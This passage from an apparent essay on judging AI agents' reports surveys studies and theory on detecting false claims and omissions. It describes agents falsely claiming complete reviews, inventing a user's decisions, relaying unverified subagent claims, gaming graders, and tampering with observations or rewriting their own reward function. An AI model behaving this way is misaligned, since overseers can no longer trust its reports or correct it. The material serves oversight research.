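The classifier's advantage over LLM judges is also smaller than one of the headline comparisons suggests. When each flags 10% of its runs, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. However, the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of the runs can find at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, and the classifier still leads on that measure, 0.83 to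 0.64.

The 0.95 that Advani reports for a classifier of AppWorld's call sequences needs more caution. The classifier was tested on the same 1,879 failures, which are labeled false successes or honest failures according to the status the agent wrote. It was therefore predicting something the operator can simply read. The test does not measure how well the classifier can tell which reports of "success" are true, which is what an operator would want to know.

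### Claims about unfinished work

Current agents still make false claims, even about work they could have finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, sets of files to review, such as the code of a billing service and a collection of mathematical proofs. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, whereas earlier work by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, used broken tools and missing files to make tasks impossible.

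A program then checked the tool calls. It counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appears in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review in 52.8%, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted the gap in 19.6%.

Even if every agent that read all the files had said so, L would be only 1 / 0.528, or about 1.9. There were 366 complete reviews and 409 false claims of completeness, so at most 47% of such claims could have been true.

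The false claims also hid errors that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these errors, compared with 32.4% for runs that read every file. They made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates should not be applied to ordinary work.

Others could copy how their evaluator divides the work. The program determines which files the agent opened, and an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, receives that list along with the agent's final text. The judge only has to identify what the text claims and compare it with the list, rather than reconstruct what happened from a long record.

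Delegation makes claims harder to trace to their source. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to hand parts of the review to subagents, the models covered more files, but each model failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass a subagent's claims on to the user without verifying them. L then has to account for errors by both the subagent and the agent that relays its claims.

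The rate in everyday use is lower, at least for the worst cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions and reports severe overselling in 1.8% of those from SWE-chat, a public collection. "Severe" means the false claim was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In one case, a tool for interviewing the user returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each, saved them as the user's choices and presented a summary of them.

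The judge in that study, Claude Opus 5, lists the agent's claims and looks for the tool output behind each, rather than giving an overall impression of the run. A claim fails if the output contradicts it, or if the agent says it verified something that it never ran or saw. A caveat excuses a claim only if it names the specific gap, so "let me know if you hit issues" does not cover tests that the agent never ran. A second model then argues the opposite case for every run flagged as severe. These precautions mostly reduce false alarms, so the true rate could be higher than 1.8%.

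### Developers' own figures

Developers also measure false claims before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a classifier that flags training episodes in which the model's final report contradicts what it did. On tasks the models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so these percentages are better for comparing models than for estimating how often they make false reports. In a separate audit with simulated users, Mythos 5.1 also made fewer false completion claims than earlier models.

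An evaluator can't use 0.18% as P(c | s₀) in the likelihood ratio, because 0.18% is the share of all episodes that contain a flagged report, while P(c | s₀) is a share of failed episodes only. In 10,000 episodes, 0.18% is 18 false reports, which would be 1.8% of failures if 1,000 episodes had failed and 45% if only 40 had. (Both failure counts are invented.) The choice of tasks also matters. Anthropic's classifier flagged about 0.20% of all training episodes for Claude Fable 5, while Smyth and colleagues found that the same model falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs.

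A test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Mythos 5, comes closer to what an evaluator needs because it begins with a failure. Anthropic gave models the record of a coding session with failing tests or missing features and asked them to summarise the work. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did so far less often, though slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose sessions in which the original model had misled the user, and the tested models summarised work they had not done themselves. The card also reports that, during internal use, Claude claimed to have tested some work end to end when it had not.

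### Training models to admit failure

The likelihood ratio improves if an agent claims success less often after failing, and developers have tried to train for this. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that change. In 93.6% of the reviews that the models left incomplete, they either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. The training may still have worked for impossible tasks, since admitting that a task is impossible is different from admitting to having skipped part of a possible one. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the rest of training still rewards work for looking complete, and they cite evidence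 that human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more correct.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tries to remove that pressure by asking for a second output. After its normal answer, the model lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed each one. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. Barak and colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can report themselves, collect a reward and keep their gains.

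In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model got the counts wrong but labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", which could fool a careless grader. Its confession reported that the letter did not meet the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%. As worded, that seems to be a share of all cases, so the share of breaches that went unconfessed would be larger. For example, if the model broke an instruction in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess to 8.8% of its breaches. To weigh a confession, an evaluator also needs to know how often the model confesses to breaches it did not commit.

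A further experiment tested whether the method works with a weak judge. OpenAI trained a model using a judge that the model could fool, and had this judge score both answers and confessions. Over training, the answers scored higher with the weak judge but were less accurate according to a stronger one. The confessions became more honest, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its breaches. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account is usually easier to produce than a coherent false one. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used little training data and computation.

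Asking a direct question may help even without special training. Anthropic gave Claude models problems whose answers could leak from files they were not supposed to use. Mythos 5 failed to report a leak in about 25% of episodes, even when instructed to. When the instructions described using leaked information as "cheating", all the Claude models were less likely to mention it. But when asked specifically about leaks in a follow-up message, the models admitted to them in the vast majority of cases.

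Such a habit would make it more useful to ask agent A whether it is sure. If the agent withdrew 90% of its false claims when asked (another invented figure), a repeated claim would multiply the odds of success by 9.9 instead of 1.04, raising the probability from 81% to 98%. This applies only to failures the agent has noticed. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model did not know it had made. An agent that doesn't know it failed gives the same answer as it would after a success, so asking again doesn't change the odds.

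## Finding what a truthful report leaves out

An agent can mislead its evaluator without making a false claim, because it usually decides which checks to run and which results to mention. Economists have studied both decisions, using prosecutors and salesmen as examples. Their results help show when an evaluator can rely on a truthful report and when it has to look for what is missing.

### Choosing what to investigate

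*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both believe that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, for example whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result truthfully.

Suppose 100 defendants come to trial, and an investigation that always established the truth would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. After an incriminating result, guilt and innocence are equally likely, so the judge has no reason to prefer either verdict. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, half of them innocent, and correctly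 acquits the other 40. If she needed slightly better than even odds to convict, a slightly more accurate investigation would still produce almost 60 convictions.

The judge reasons correctly. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why, and her probability of guilt averages 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3 over all the cases, as Bayes' rule requires. Yet she reaches the right verdict in only 70 cases out of 100, the same number she would get right by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence.

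A coding agent that picks its own tests is in the prosecutor's position. Suppose 30% of its changes work, and it picks tests that all of the working changes and 3/7 of the broken ones pass. It reports every result. An evaluator that approves any change at least 50% likely to work will approve 60% of the changes, and half of those will be broken.

The evaluator can respond by raising its standard. If a share p of cases is sound and the evaluator accepts a case only when the probability that it is sound is at least t (with t above p), the reporter can get at most p/t of its cases accepted. With p at 0.3 and t at 0.9, that is 33% of cases, of which one in ten is faulty. The stricter standard gives the reporter a reason to run more demanding tests, whereas the harsher penalty for false claims in the airline example didn't help the evaluator because the evidence stayed the same.

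This assumes that the evaluator knows how lenient the investigation was. Suppose it reads "all tests passed" and wrongly believes that only 10% of broken changes would pass. It will put the probability that the change works at 81%, when the true figure is 50%. An evaluator that chooses the tests itself avoids the problem. If the agent has to choose them, the evaluator should at least run them on some changes it knows are broken.

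### What silence gives away

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can conceal any of the data he has about his product, unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who can't withhold a result once he has it. The salesman can't misreport the data, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached the same conclusion about sellers who know the quality of their goods.

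*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the usual explanation in plain language, which starts with the reporter who has the best news. Suppose an agent's work has a true score from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and the agent can either show the score or say nothing. If every agent said nothing, the evaluator would credit each with the average, 5.5, so agents with 6 or more would do better to show their scores. Silence would then mean a score from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so agents with a 4 or 5 would show theirs. The average of the remaining scores would be 2, so agents with a 3 would show theirs, and then agents with a 2. Only agents with a 1 would have nothing to gain by showing their scores, so the evaluator could infer that any silent agent had a 1.

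This result is much more hopeful than the prosecutor's, but it depends on its conditions. For instance, if an agent loses the equivalent of 2.25 points by showing a score, the process stops with scores from 1 to 5 still hidden, because an agent with a 5 would gain only 2 points by showing it.

The evaluator must also know that the reporter has something to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, and the buyer can't tell whether his silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Suppose half the goods are of high quality and 20% of tests are inconclusive. The seller is silent about 60% of his goods: 20% because the test was inconclusive and 40% because it showed low quality. Half of the goods with inconclusive tests, or 10% of the total,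 are of high quality, so a buyer who hears nothing should put the chance of high quality at 10 in 60, or about 17%. If half the tests were inconclusive, the chance would be 33%, because silence is weaker evidence of bad news when the reporter more often has an innocent reason for it.

*Silence is Safest* describes another exception, where a firm isn't sure what its audience wants to hear. A reporter that doesn't know which facts count in its favour has less reason to volunteer them.

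An evaluator can bring its situation closer to Milgrom's by giving the agent a form with a field for each test and requiring "passed", "failed", "inconclusive" or "not run" in each, so that an empty field stands out. It can then compare the "inconclusive" and "not run" entries with a log that the agent didn't write. This works only for items someone thought to put on the form. In a free-text report, the evaluator has to notice what is missing without this help.

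### How well language models notice gaps

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very easy version of this in *AbsenceBench*. They gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers removed, and asked for the missing ones. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. A program that compares two files line by line would solve the task perfectly.

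The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, reached an average F1 score of 71.2%. (F1 combines the share of missing items that the model finds with the share of its answers that are right.) No model scored above 40% on the software changes. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on software changes. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for anyone looking for a single omission.

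Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, which a language model uses to relate pieces of text to each other. A missing line leaves no text for the mechanism to work with. As a test, they put a placeholder wherever they had removed a line, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marked gap is easier to find for other reasons too. An evaluator can't use this remedy, because it would need to know where the gaps are. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better on copies without placeholders.

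In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed incomplete sets of acceptable answers, such as synonyms for a word in a given sense. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered the missing members only 10 to 15% of the time, although they suggested about 1.1 additions per item even when the set was complete. A frontier model reported omissions far more often but was not clearly better at identifying what was missing. Where the complete set was known for certain, its detection rate was indistinguishable from its false alarm rate.

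### Omissions in clinical notes

Real reports usually reword, condense and reorder their source rather than copy it with lines removed, and they may leave things out for good reason. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied one such kind of report, the clinical notes that an AI scribe drafts from a conversation between doctor and patient. They cite three audits by human reviewers in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in these notes.

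Testing whether judges can find omissions requires notes known to be missing a specific fact. Clinicians' notes couldn't serve as the standard, because when Fox and colleagues compared 98 of them with their transcripts, every one had at least one material discrepancy. Instead, models listed the facts in each transcript, other models audited the list, and the note was repaired until it matched. One fact was then removed. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification. In most of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

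The benchmark has 500 pairs, each made up of a flawed note and a clean version of it. The flawed note lacks a fact in 298 pairs and contains something added or altered in the other 202. The results below come from 495 of these pairs.

Fox and colleagues tested eight judges, one for each combination of three two-way choices. Some judges were asked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others were also asked whether anything important was missing. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score from 0 to 10. Some answered once, and others answered eight times and had their answers combined. Every judge read the transcript, so it always had the evidence needed to find the omission.

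The paired ranking score is the share of pairs in which a judge scores the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Even the best judge scored only 0.68 on clinically critical omissions.

A deployed judge sees one note at a time, without a clean version of the same note for comparison. In this setting, the best score-based design flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean ones. Yes-or-no judges that checked for missing information flagged 40 to 42% of notes with omissions, but also about 32% of clean notes.

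Rewording the prompt did little. The judge that Fox and colleagues' company uses in production contains the instruction "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't raise detection. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6% and left the false alarm rate at 12.1%. The paired ranking score was still only 0.556, however. An automatic search for better prompts found none that helped under the same limits on the judge's output.

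These results are limited because the judges had no opportunity to reason before they answered. On a smaller set of pairs, allowing a lot of reasoning raised one judge's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. It also raised scores on added and altered content, so the gap between those scores and the omission score didn't close. Judges from a second model family also did much better on added and altered content than on omissions, although one of them could detect some omissions on single notes.

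Human reviewers may not share this imbalance. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a different task, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, whether these were omissions or false statements.

### List the facts, then check each one

"Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing in particular to look for. Fox and colleagues got better results by turning it into a series of questions about whether something is present:

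1. Extract the important facts from the source alone, without showing the model the report. In the clinical test this gave about 39 facts per consultation.
2. Audit the list. Remove duplicates and anything that the source doesn't support, and grade how serious it would be to leave each fact out.
3. For each fact, ask whether the report contains it.
4. Flag the report if any fact graded critical is absent.

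On the smaller set of pairs, the critical-fact rule caught 20.6% of omissions at a false alarm rate of 2.1%. Using the same answers to calculate the share of facts each report covers, and flagging low scores, caught only 7.6% at the same false alarm rate. One missing fact out of 38 hardly changes that share, which averaged 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission.

The list alone isn't enough either. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for a single overall score, its paired ranking score rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate answer about each fact raised it to 0.786.

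A single prompt can also find omissions. The automatic search had produced a prompt for listing the transcript's facts and then checking the note for each one, but the judge had no room to reason through these steps during the search. With that room, the judge using this prompt became the best detector in the study. The table compares both methods with three of the ordinary judges. The last two columns give the share of notes flagged when the judge sees one note at a time.

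| Method | Ranking score, added or altered | Ranking score, omitted | Omissions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by transcript? Yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Supported and complete? Yes or no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Supported and complete? Score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
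| Single prompt that lists facts first | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The pipeline costs $0.45 per note and identifies the missing fact. The single prompt costs about a tenth of that but returns only a score. The user treats any score below 10 out of 10 as a flag. The pipeline is poor at detecting added or altered content, since an invented statement doesn't make any true fact disappear. Anyone who uses it needs a second judge to detect false statements.

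A flag from either method is stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of notes lack an important fact. About 80% of the pipeline's flags would then be right, and about 72% of the single prompt's. But 25% of the notes that the pipeline passed would still lack an important fact, as would 22% of those that the single prompt passed. Using both methods would help less than their separate misses suggest, because they often miss the same consultations. The benchmark's pairs come from 112 consultations. The pipeline flagged no faulty note in 53 of them, and the single prompt flagged none in 35. Both methods missed 28 consultations, compared with the 17 or so expected if their misses were independent.

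Both methods fail when the note still states the removed fact elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, which is about its false alarm rate. The omission can still matter even though the fact remains in the note, because in 55 of the 61 such notes in the whole benchmark, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who looks for a finding under "examination" won't see it there, even if the assessment further down relies on it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

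The lead author works at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and the study recommends a pipeline that its authors designed. He was also the physician who judged ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. He sided with the pipeline every time, though he didn't know which system had given which verdict. Fox and colleagues have released the pairs, prompts and verdicts, so others can repeat the comparison. They acknowledge that no outside clinician has confirmed that the omissions they constructed match real documentation failures.

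Their test on real notes shows why an operator should expect to set the threshold using its own reports. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those without one, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes leave out more than one fact, including facts that don't matter much, and some of the false alarms may be omissions that the human-checked audit missed. After Fox and colleagues reset the single prompt's threshold on these notes, it flagged 32.2% of notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of those without one.

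### When the source is missing

The first step of the procedure, listing what happened, requires the source. For an agent's report, the source would be the log of its tool calls and their results, or the files it worked on. An evaluator that has only the report can still list the items any complete report of that kind should contain, such as the amount refunded or the number of tests that failed, and ask about any that are missing.

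Checking a report against its source can only find omissions of things the source recorded. If a doctor notices a rash but doesn't mention it aloud, the transcript has no record of it, and checking the note against the transcript won't show that anything is missing. Similarly, in the graphics-driver installation, the assistant discarded the error messages before they reached the log, so a check against the log wouldn't find them. Someone has to check separately whether the source itself is complete.

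Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, use the source in another way. They change one fact in it, for example from "three quarters of primary schools performed well" to "two thirds", and measure how much less likely a language model finds the existing summary. If S is the summary, X the source and X′ the changed source, the measure is

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′),

where ℓ is the average log-probability that the model gives to each piece of the summary's text. A summary that includes the fact should become noticeably less likely, so a small Δ suggests an omission.

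Averaging over up to three replacements gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model, on 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.64. However, Δ also responds to rewording that keeps the meaning the same. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted this response from the effect of a single replacement, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.62. The method also needs someone to name the fact first, so it could replace the third step of the procedure but not the first.

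### The same facts in different words

A report can contain every relevant fact and still influence the verdict through its wording or order, including when the judge is a language model. This can't happen in Milgrom's theory, where ideal reasoners form identical beliefs from any two observations that are equally likely in every state, whatever form the observations take.

The order of a prompt can affect a model's answer even when the material is identical. Fu and colleagues put the instructions before the documents in most of their tests. When they moved the instructions to the end, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1%, and GPT-4.1-mini's score on number sequences fell from 54.2% to 42.5%. Claude's score on number sequences barely changed. These tests measured how accurately old models found missing lines, so they don't show whether order also affects a model's approval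 of a favourably written report.

The rewritten messages with which Advani swayed two judges are closer to the usual worry, but they replaced an admission of failure with a claim of success, which changes what the report asserts as well as its tone. The difference between changing tone and changing content isn't always obvious. One of the reference notes that Fox and colleagues audited turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. This removes the doctor's uncertainty, a fact that bears on the verdict, though a reader might take it for tidier wording.

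A test for framing can also use pairs, but here both reports should receive the same verdict. The tester writes two versions of each report, one favourable in tone or order and one unfavourable, and checks both against the same list of facts, including any hedges. The judge should accept the favourable and unfavourable versions about equally often.

Showing the judge each version twice also helps, because some verdicts change without any rewording. Fox and colleagues' eight judges gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. If a similarly consistent judge gave different verdicts on 12 of 100 pairs of versions, about 7 of those differences could have occurred without the rewording.

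### An opposing reporter

An evaluator that can't read the source could have a second reporter read it, one with a reason to reveal what the first would hide. If one reporter wants the evaluator to accept a claim and the other wants it to reject the claim, almost any fact that bears on the verdict helps one of them. The evaluator then doesn't need its own list of what might be missing, if the opposing reporter knows the facts and can prove them.

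Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested such an arrangement in 2024, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judge had to answer questions about a passage they couldn't read. Two language models that could read it argued for different answers, only one of which was right. They could quote the passage, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. Language model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate. Human judges chose it 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

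The models are now old, and the set-up was favourable. One of the two answers was always right, the passage contained what the debaters needed, and the program exposed any invented quotation. A genuine quotation can still mislead if the next sentence changes its meaning, but the opponent can then quote that sentence. Without the program, the judge would have been back to its original problem of deciding which debater to believe about the text.

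The arrangement stops working if both reporters benefit from staying silent. In an invented example, suppose that 20% of reports conceal a serious fault, and that a second reporter who wants to expose faults reveals 90% of them and never raises a false one. If that reporter raises nothing, the chance of a concealed fault falls from 20% to about 2%. If the second reporter also gains when the evaluator accepts the work, and reveals only 5% of the faults, its silence lowers the chance only to about 19%. A subagent and the agent that passes on its results may share this interest in silence when both are rewarded for a task that looks complete. Two debaters may also share it if the missing fact would weaken both their answers.

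Adding a reporter can even do harm. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers people who start with different beliefs. Roughly, each expects better evidence to bring the other's belief closer, on average, to his own starting belief. A reporter who expects someone else to provide evidence therefore expects the evaluator to move partway towards his view anyway, and has less to gain from providing his own. If disclosing evidence takes money or effort, each reporter may leave it to the other, and the evaluator can end up worse off than with one reporter.

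When the burden falls on concealing information instead of disclosing it, Kartik and colleagues find that, under some conditions, each reporter reveals more because the other does. An operator who wants an opposing reporter to help should therefore make disclosure easy, for instance by letting either side attach a log entry without writing an argument around it. Penalties for omissions discovered later would make concealment riskier.

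## Checking measurements for tampering

Opposing reporters can only quote what the log contains. If the agent has changed how the log records events, both will quote the same false entries, and any check against the log will confirm them. Anyone who relies on a log, a camera or a meter therefore needs a way to tell whether the agent has interfered with it.

### The measuring relation

Everitt and colleagues write an observation as a function of two things:

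O = O(S; θ).

S is the part of the world that matters for the task, and θ is the measuring relation, which determines how S shows up in the observation. For a thermometer, S is the room's temperature, and θ covers the instrument's calibration, its position and its connection to the display. An agent that must raise the reading to 21°C can heat the room, which changes S, or it can tamper by pushing θ outside its intended range.

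Their running example is a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent moves objects by walking into them, and its task is to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The program that computes its reward receives only an image of four tiles near the agent, and it counts the diamonds in the latest image of the goal area. Two special tiles change θ. Visiting one adds a fake diamond to the image, and visiting the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to a camera lens, because they stay in view wherever the agent goes.

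The grid contains one real diamond, so an honest agent can get credit for one. An agent that collects four fakes and then walks to the goal area gets credit for four, the most the image can show, without moving anything.

An evaluator could detect the trick from a record of the agent's moves. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed sequence of moves reliably completes the task, a reward function based on the whole history can reward only that sequence. In the grid, the sequence is one step up, one step to the right, and stop. They doubt that this is practical, since anyone who could write such a reward function could more easily program the moves. An evaluator can still use the record less strictly, by discounting every image taken after the agent visits a special tile. This only works if the agent can't also alter the record.

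### Altering the evaluator instead of its input

An agent can also leave the image accurate and change the program that scores it, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent is supposed to learn from its user whether to collect rocks or diamonds, but gets more reward by rewriting its own reward function and avoiding correction. An agent scored by an LLM judge could do the equivalent by changing the judge's instructions or the passing score.

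This kind of interference is easier to check for, because the evaluator is a program and its operator can run it on any input. The operator can keep some old cases out of the agent's reach, rerun the evaluator on them, and compare the new verdicts with the original ones. If the program is deterministic, any difference means something has changed. An LLM judge's verdicts may differ without tampering, as when recall dropped after a software update in Mohammadi's test.

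The measuring relation is harder to test this way because its input is a state of the world, and nobody can put every possible state in front of a camera.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Everitt and colleagues also develop Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on the agent's model of the world. An agent that plans ahead keeps a belief state B, a summary of its past actions and observations that it uses to predict its next observation. The reward is then a function of B instead of O. In the grid, an agent that has just added four fake diamonds has good reason to remember that they are fake, because this helps it predict what it will observe next. For instance, adding a fifth fake clears them all from the view. The agent's belief still places the one real diamond outside the goal area, so it earns nothing for the fakes.

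For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the belief correctly. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another might store it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. Further training could change the encoding, or the agent could change it. Everitt and colleagues describe a design in which the agent plans at each step as if its present model will also choose all its later actions. This gives the agent no reason to change the encoding. Their argument assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the outside world only through the agent's actions.

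The belief must also contain the answer. It can't hold more information than the history it summarises, and training a model to predict observations encourages it to track the diamond only if some possible future observation would reveal where the diamond is. The grid meets this condition because the agent's view starts out accurate and the agent can restore it. But if an agent deletes the only record of a payment and will never encounter any consequence of that payment, it can lose track of whether the payment happened without its predictions getting worse. An outside evaluator also needs a way to access the agent's beliefs.

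### Testing the instrument

Arms inspectors have to trust radiation detectors that someone may have altered since the last inspection. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) proposes a test for them:

1. While the detector is still sound, choose a random sequence of settings and record a radiation spectrum at each one.
2. Store the settings and the spectra.
3. After any period in which someone could have tampered with the detector, run it through the same settings again.
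4. Compare each new spectrum with the old one.

A spectrum is a set of counts, one for each band of energy. Radioactive decay is random, so the counts differ somewhat even if nobody has touched the detector. If p and p′ are the old and new counts in a band, the comparison uses

χ² = Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′), summed over the bands,

divided by the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of bands. The result should be close to 1 for an unchanged detector. A much larger value suggests that the detector has changed. A value far below 1 is also suspicious, because it means that the spectra are more alike than chance allows, as they might be if the detector were replaying stored data.

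Testing more settings makes the test more thorough but produces more false alarms. With 100 settings and a 1% false alarm rate at each, an untouched detector would raise at least one alarm 63% of the time. Lowering the rate at each setting to 0.01% brings the overall rate back to about 1% but makes small changes harder to detect.

*Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) extends the method to comparisons between different detectors. This is harder because the difference between detectors depends non-linearly on the settings. Inspectors have to examine the results setting by setting, and a single threshold may not be enough.

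Someone who relies on an agent's logs could apply the idea by making small transactions of known amounts at random times and checking that the log records them correctly. The agent must not be able to tell these transactions from ordinary ones. Even then, the test only shows whether the log was accurate when tested.

Another check is to look for the effects that a real change would have. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) separates unusual readings caused by a faulty measurement from those caused by a change in the underlying process, and models them as different interventions on a graph of causes and effects. Suppose a power plant's meter suddenly shows twice the usual output. More electricity should reach the grid if the output has really doubled, but not if only the meter has changed.

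### Five thermometers

The power plant example uses a second measurement to check the first. Engineers who study attacks on control systems have worked out how many measurements it takes to recover the truth when some of them are false. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, allow an attacker to make corrupted sensors report anything at all, and limit only how many sensors the attacker controls. If each of p sensors reads the state directly and at most q are corrupted, the state is recoverable only if

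p > 2q.

Suppose a room at 20°C has five thermometers, of which at most two are corrupted. If two report 30°C, the readings are 20, 20, 20, 30 and 30. A true temperature of 20°C would require two corrupted thermometers, while 30°C would require three, so the temperature must be 20°C. If a third thermometer also reports 30°C, the same reasoning gives the wrong answer. With four thermometers and two corrupted, the readings could be 20, 20, 30 and 30, which fit either temperature equally well.

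Real thermometers don't agree exactly, so the evaluator can take the median, the middle of the five readings. If at most two are corrupted, the median stays within the range of the uncorrupted readings. But a single thermometer that reports 1,000°C can shift the average by almost 200 degrees.

Many sensors don't read the whole state directly. For these, Fawzi and colleagues prove a more general condition: any two possible states must produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the observation period. Suppose only 2q sensors distinguish state a from state b, and these are split into two groups of q. If the state is a and the first group falsely shows the values for b, the readings are the same as if the state were b and the second group falsely showed the values for a. The evaluator therefore can't tell whether the state is a or b.

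Protection against tampering therefore depends on how many sensors would detect the particular failure. For example, an airline might keep five records of each refund, but only two include the amount. If the agent can alter one of those two, the evaluator can't tell which amount is right, and the other three records don't help.

Waiting may help. A bank statement doesn't show a refund on the day it is made but will show it later, and so becomes a third record of the refund. In the mathematical model, a sensor that can't detect a difference at first can detect it once the difference has spread through the system. For almost all systems of the kind Fawzi and colleagues study, the evaluator can eventually tolerate any number of corrupted sensors below half. This result assumes that the system is linear, follows known rules and has no measurement noise, and that the attacker controls the same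 sensors throughout. An agent that gains control of more records while the evaluator waits would break the last assumption.

An evaluator that can decline to judge a case needs fewer honest sensors. If at least one of five exact thermometers is honest and all five agree, their reading must be right. If they disagree, the evaluator knows at least one reading is wrong, but not what the temperature is. Accepting only unanimous readings protects against up to four corrupted thermometers, but a single corrupted one can block judgment in every case.

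### One cause behind every reading

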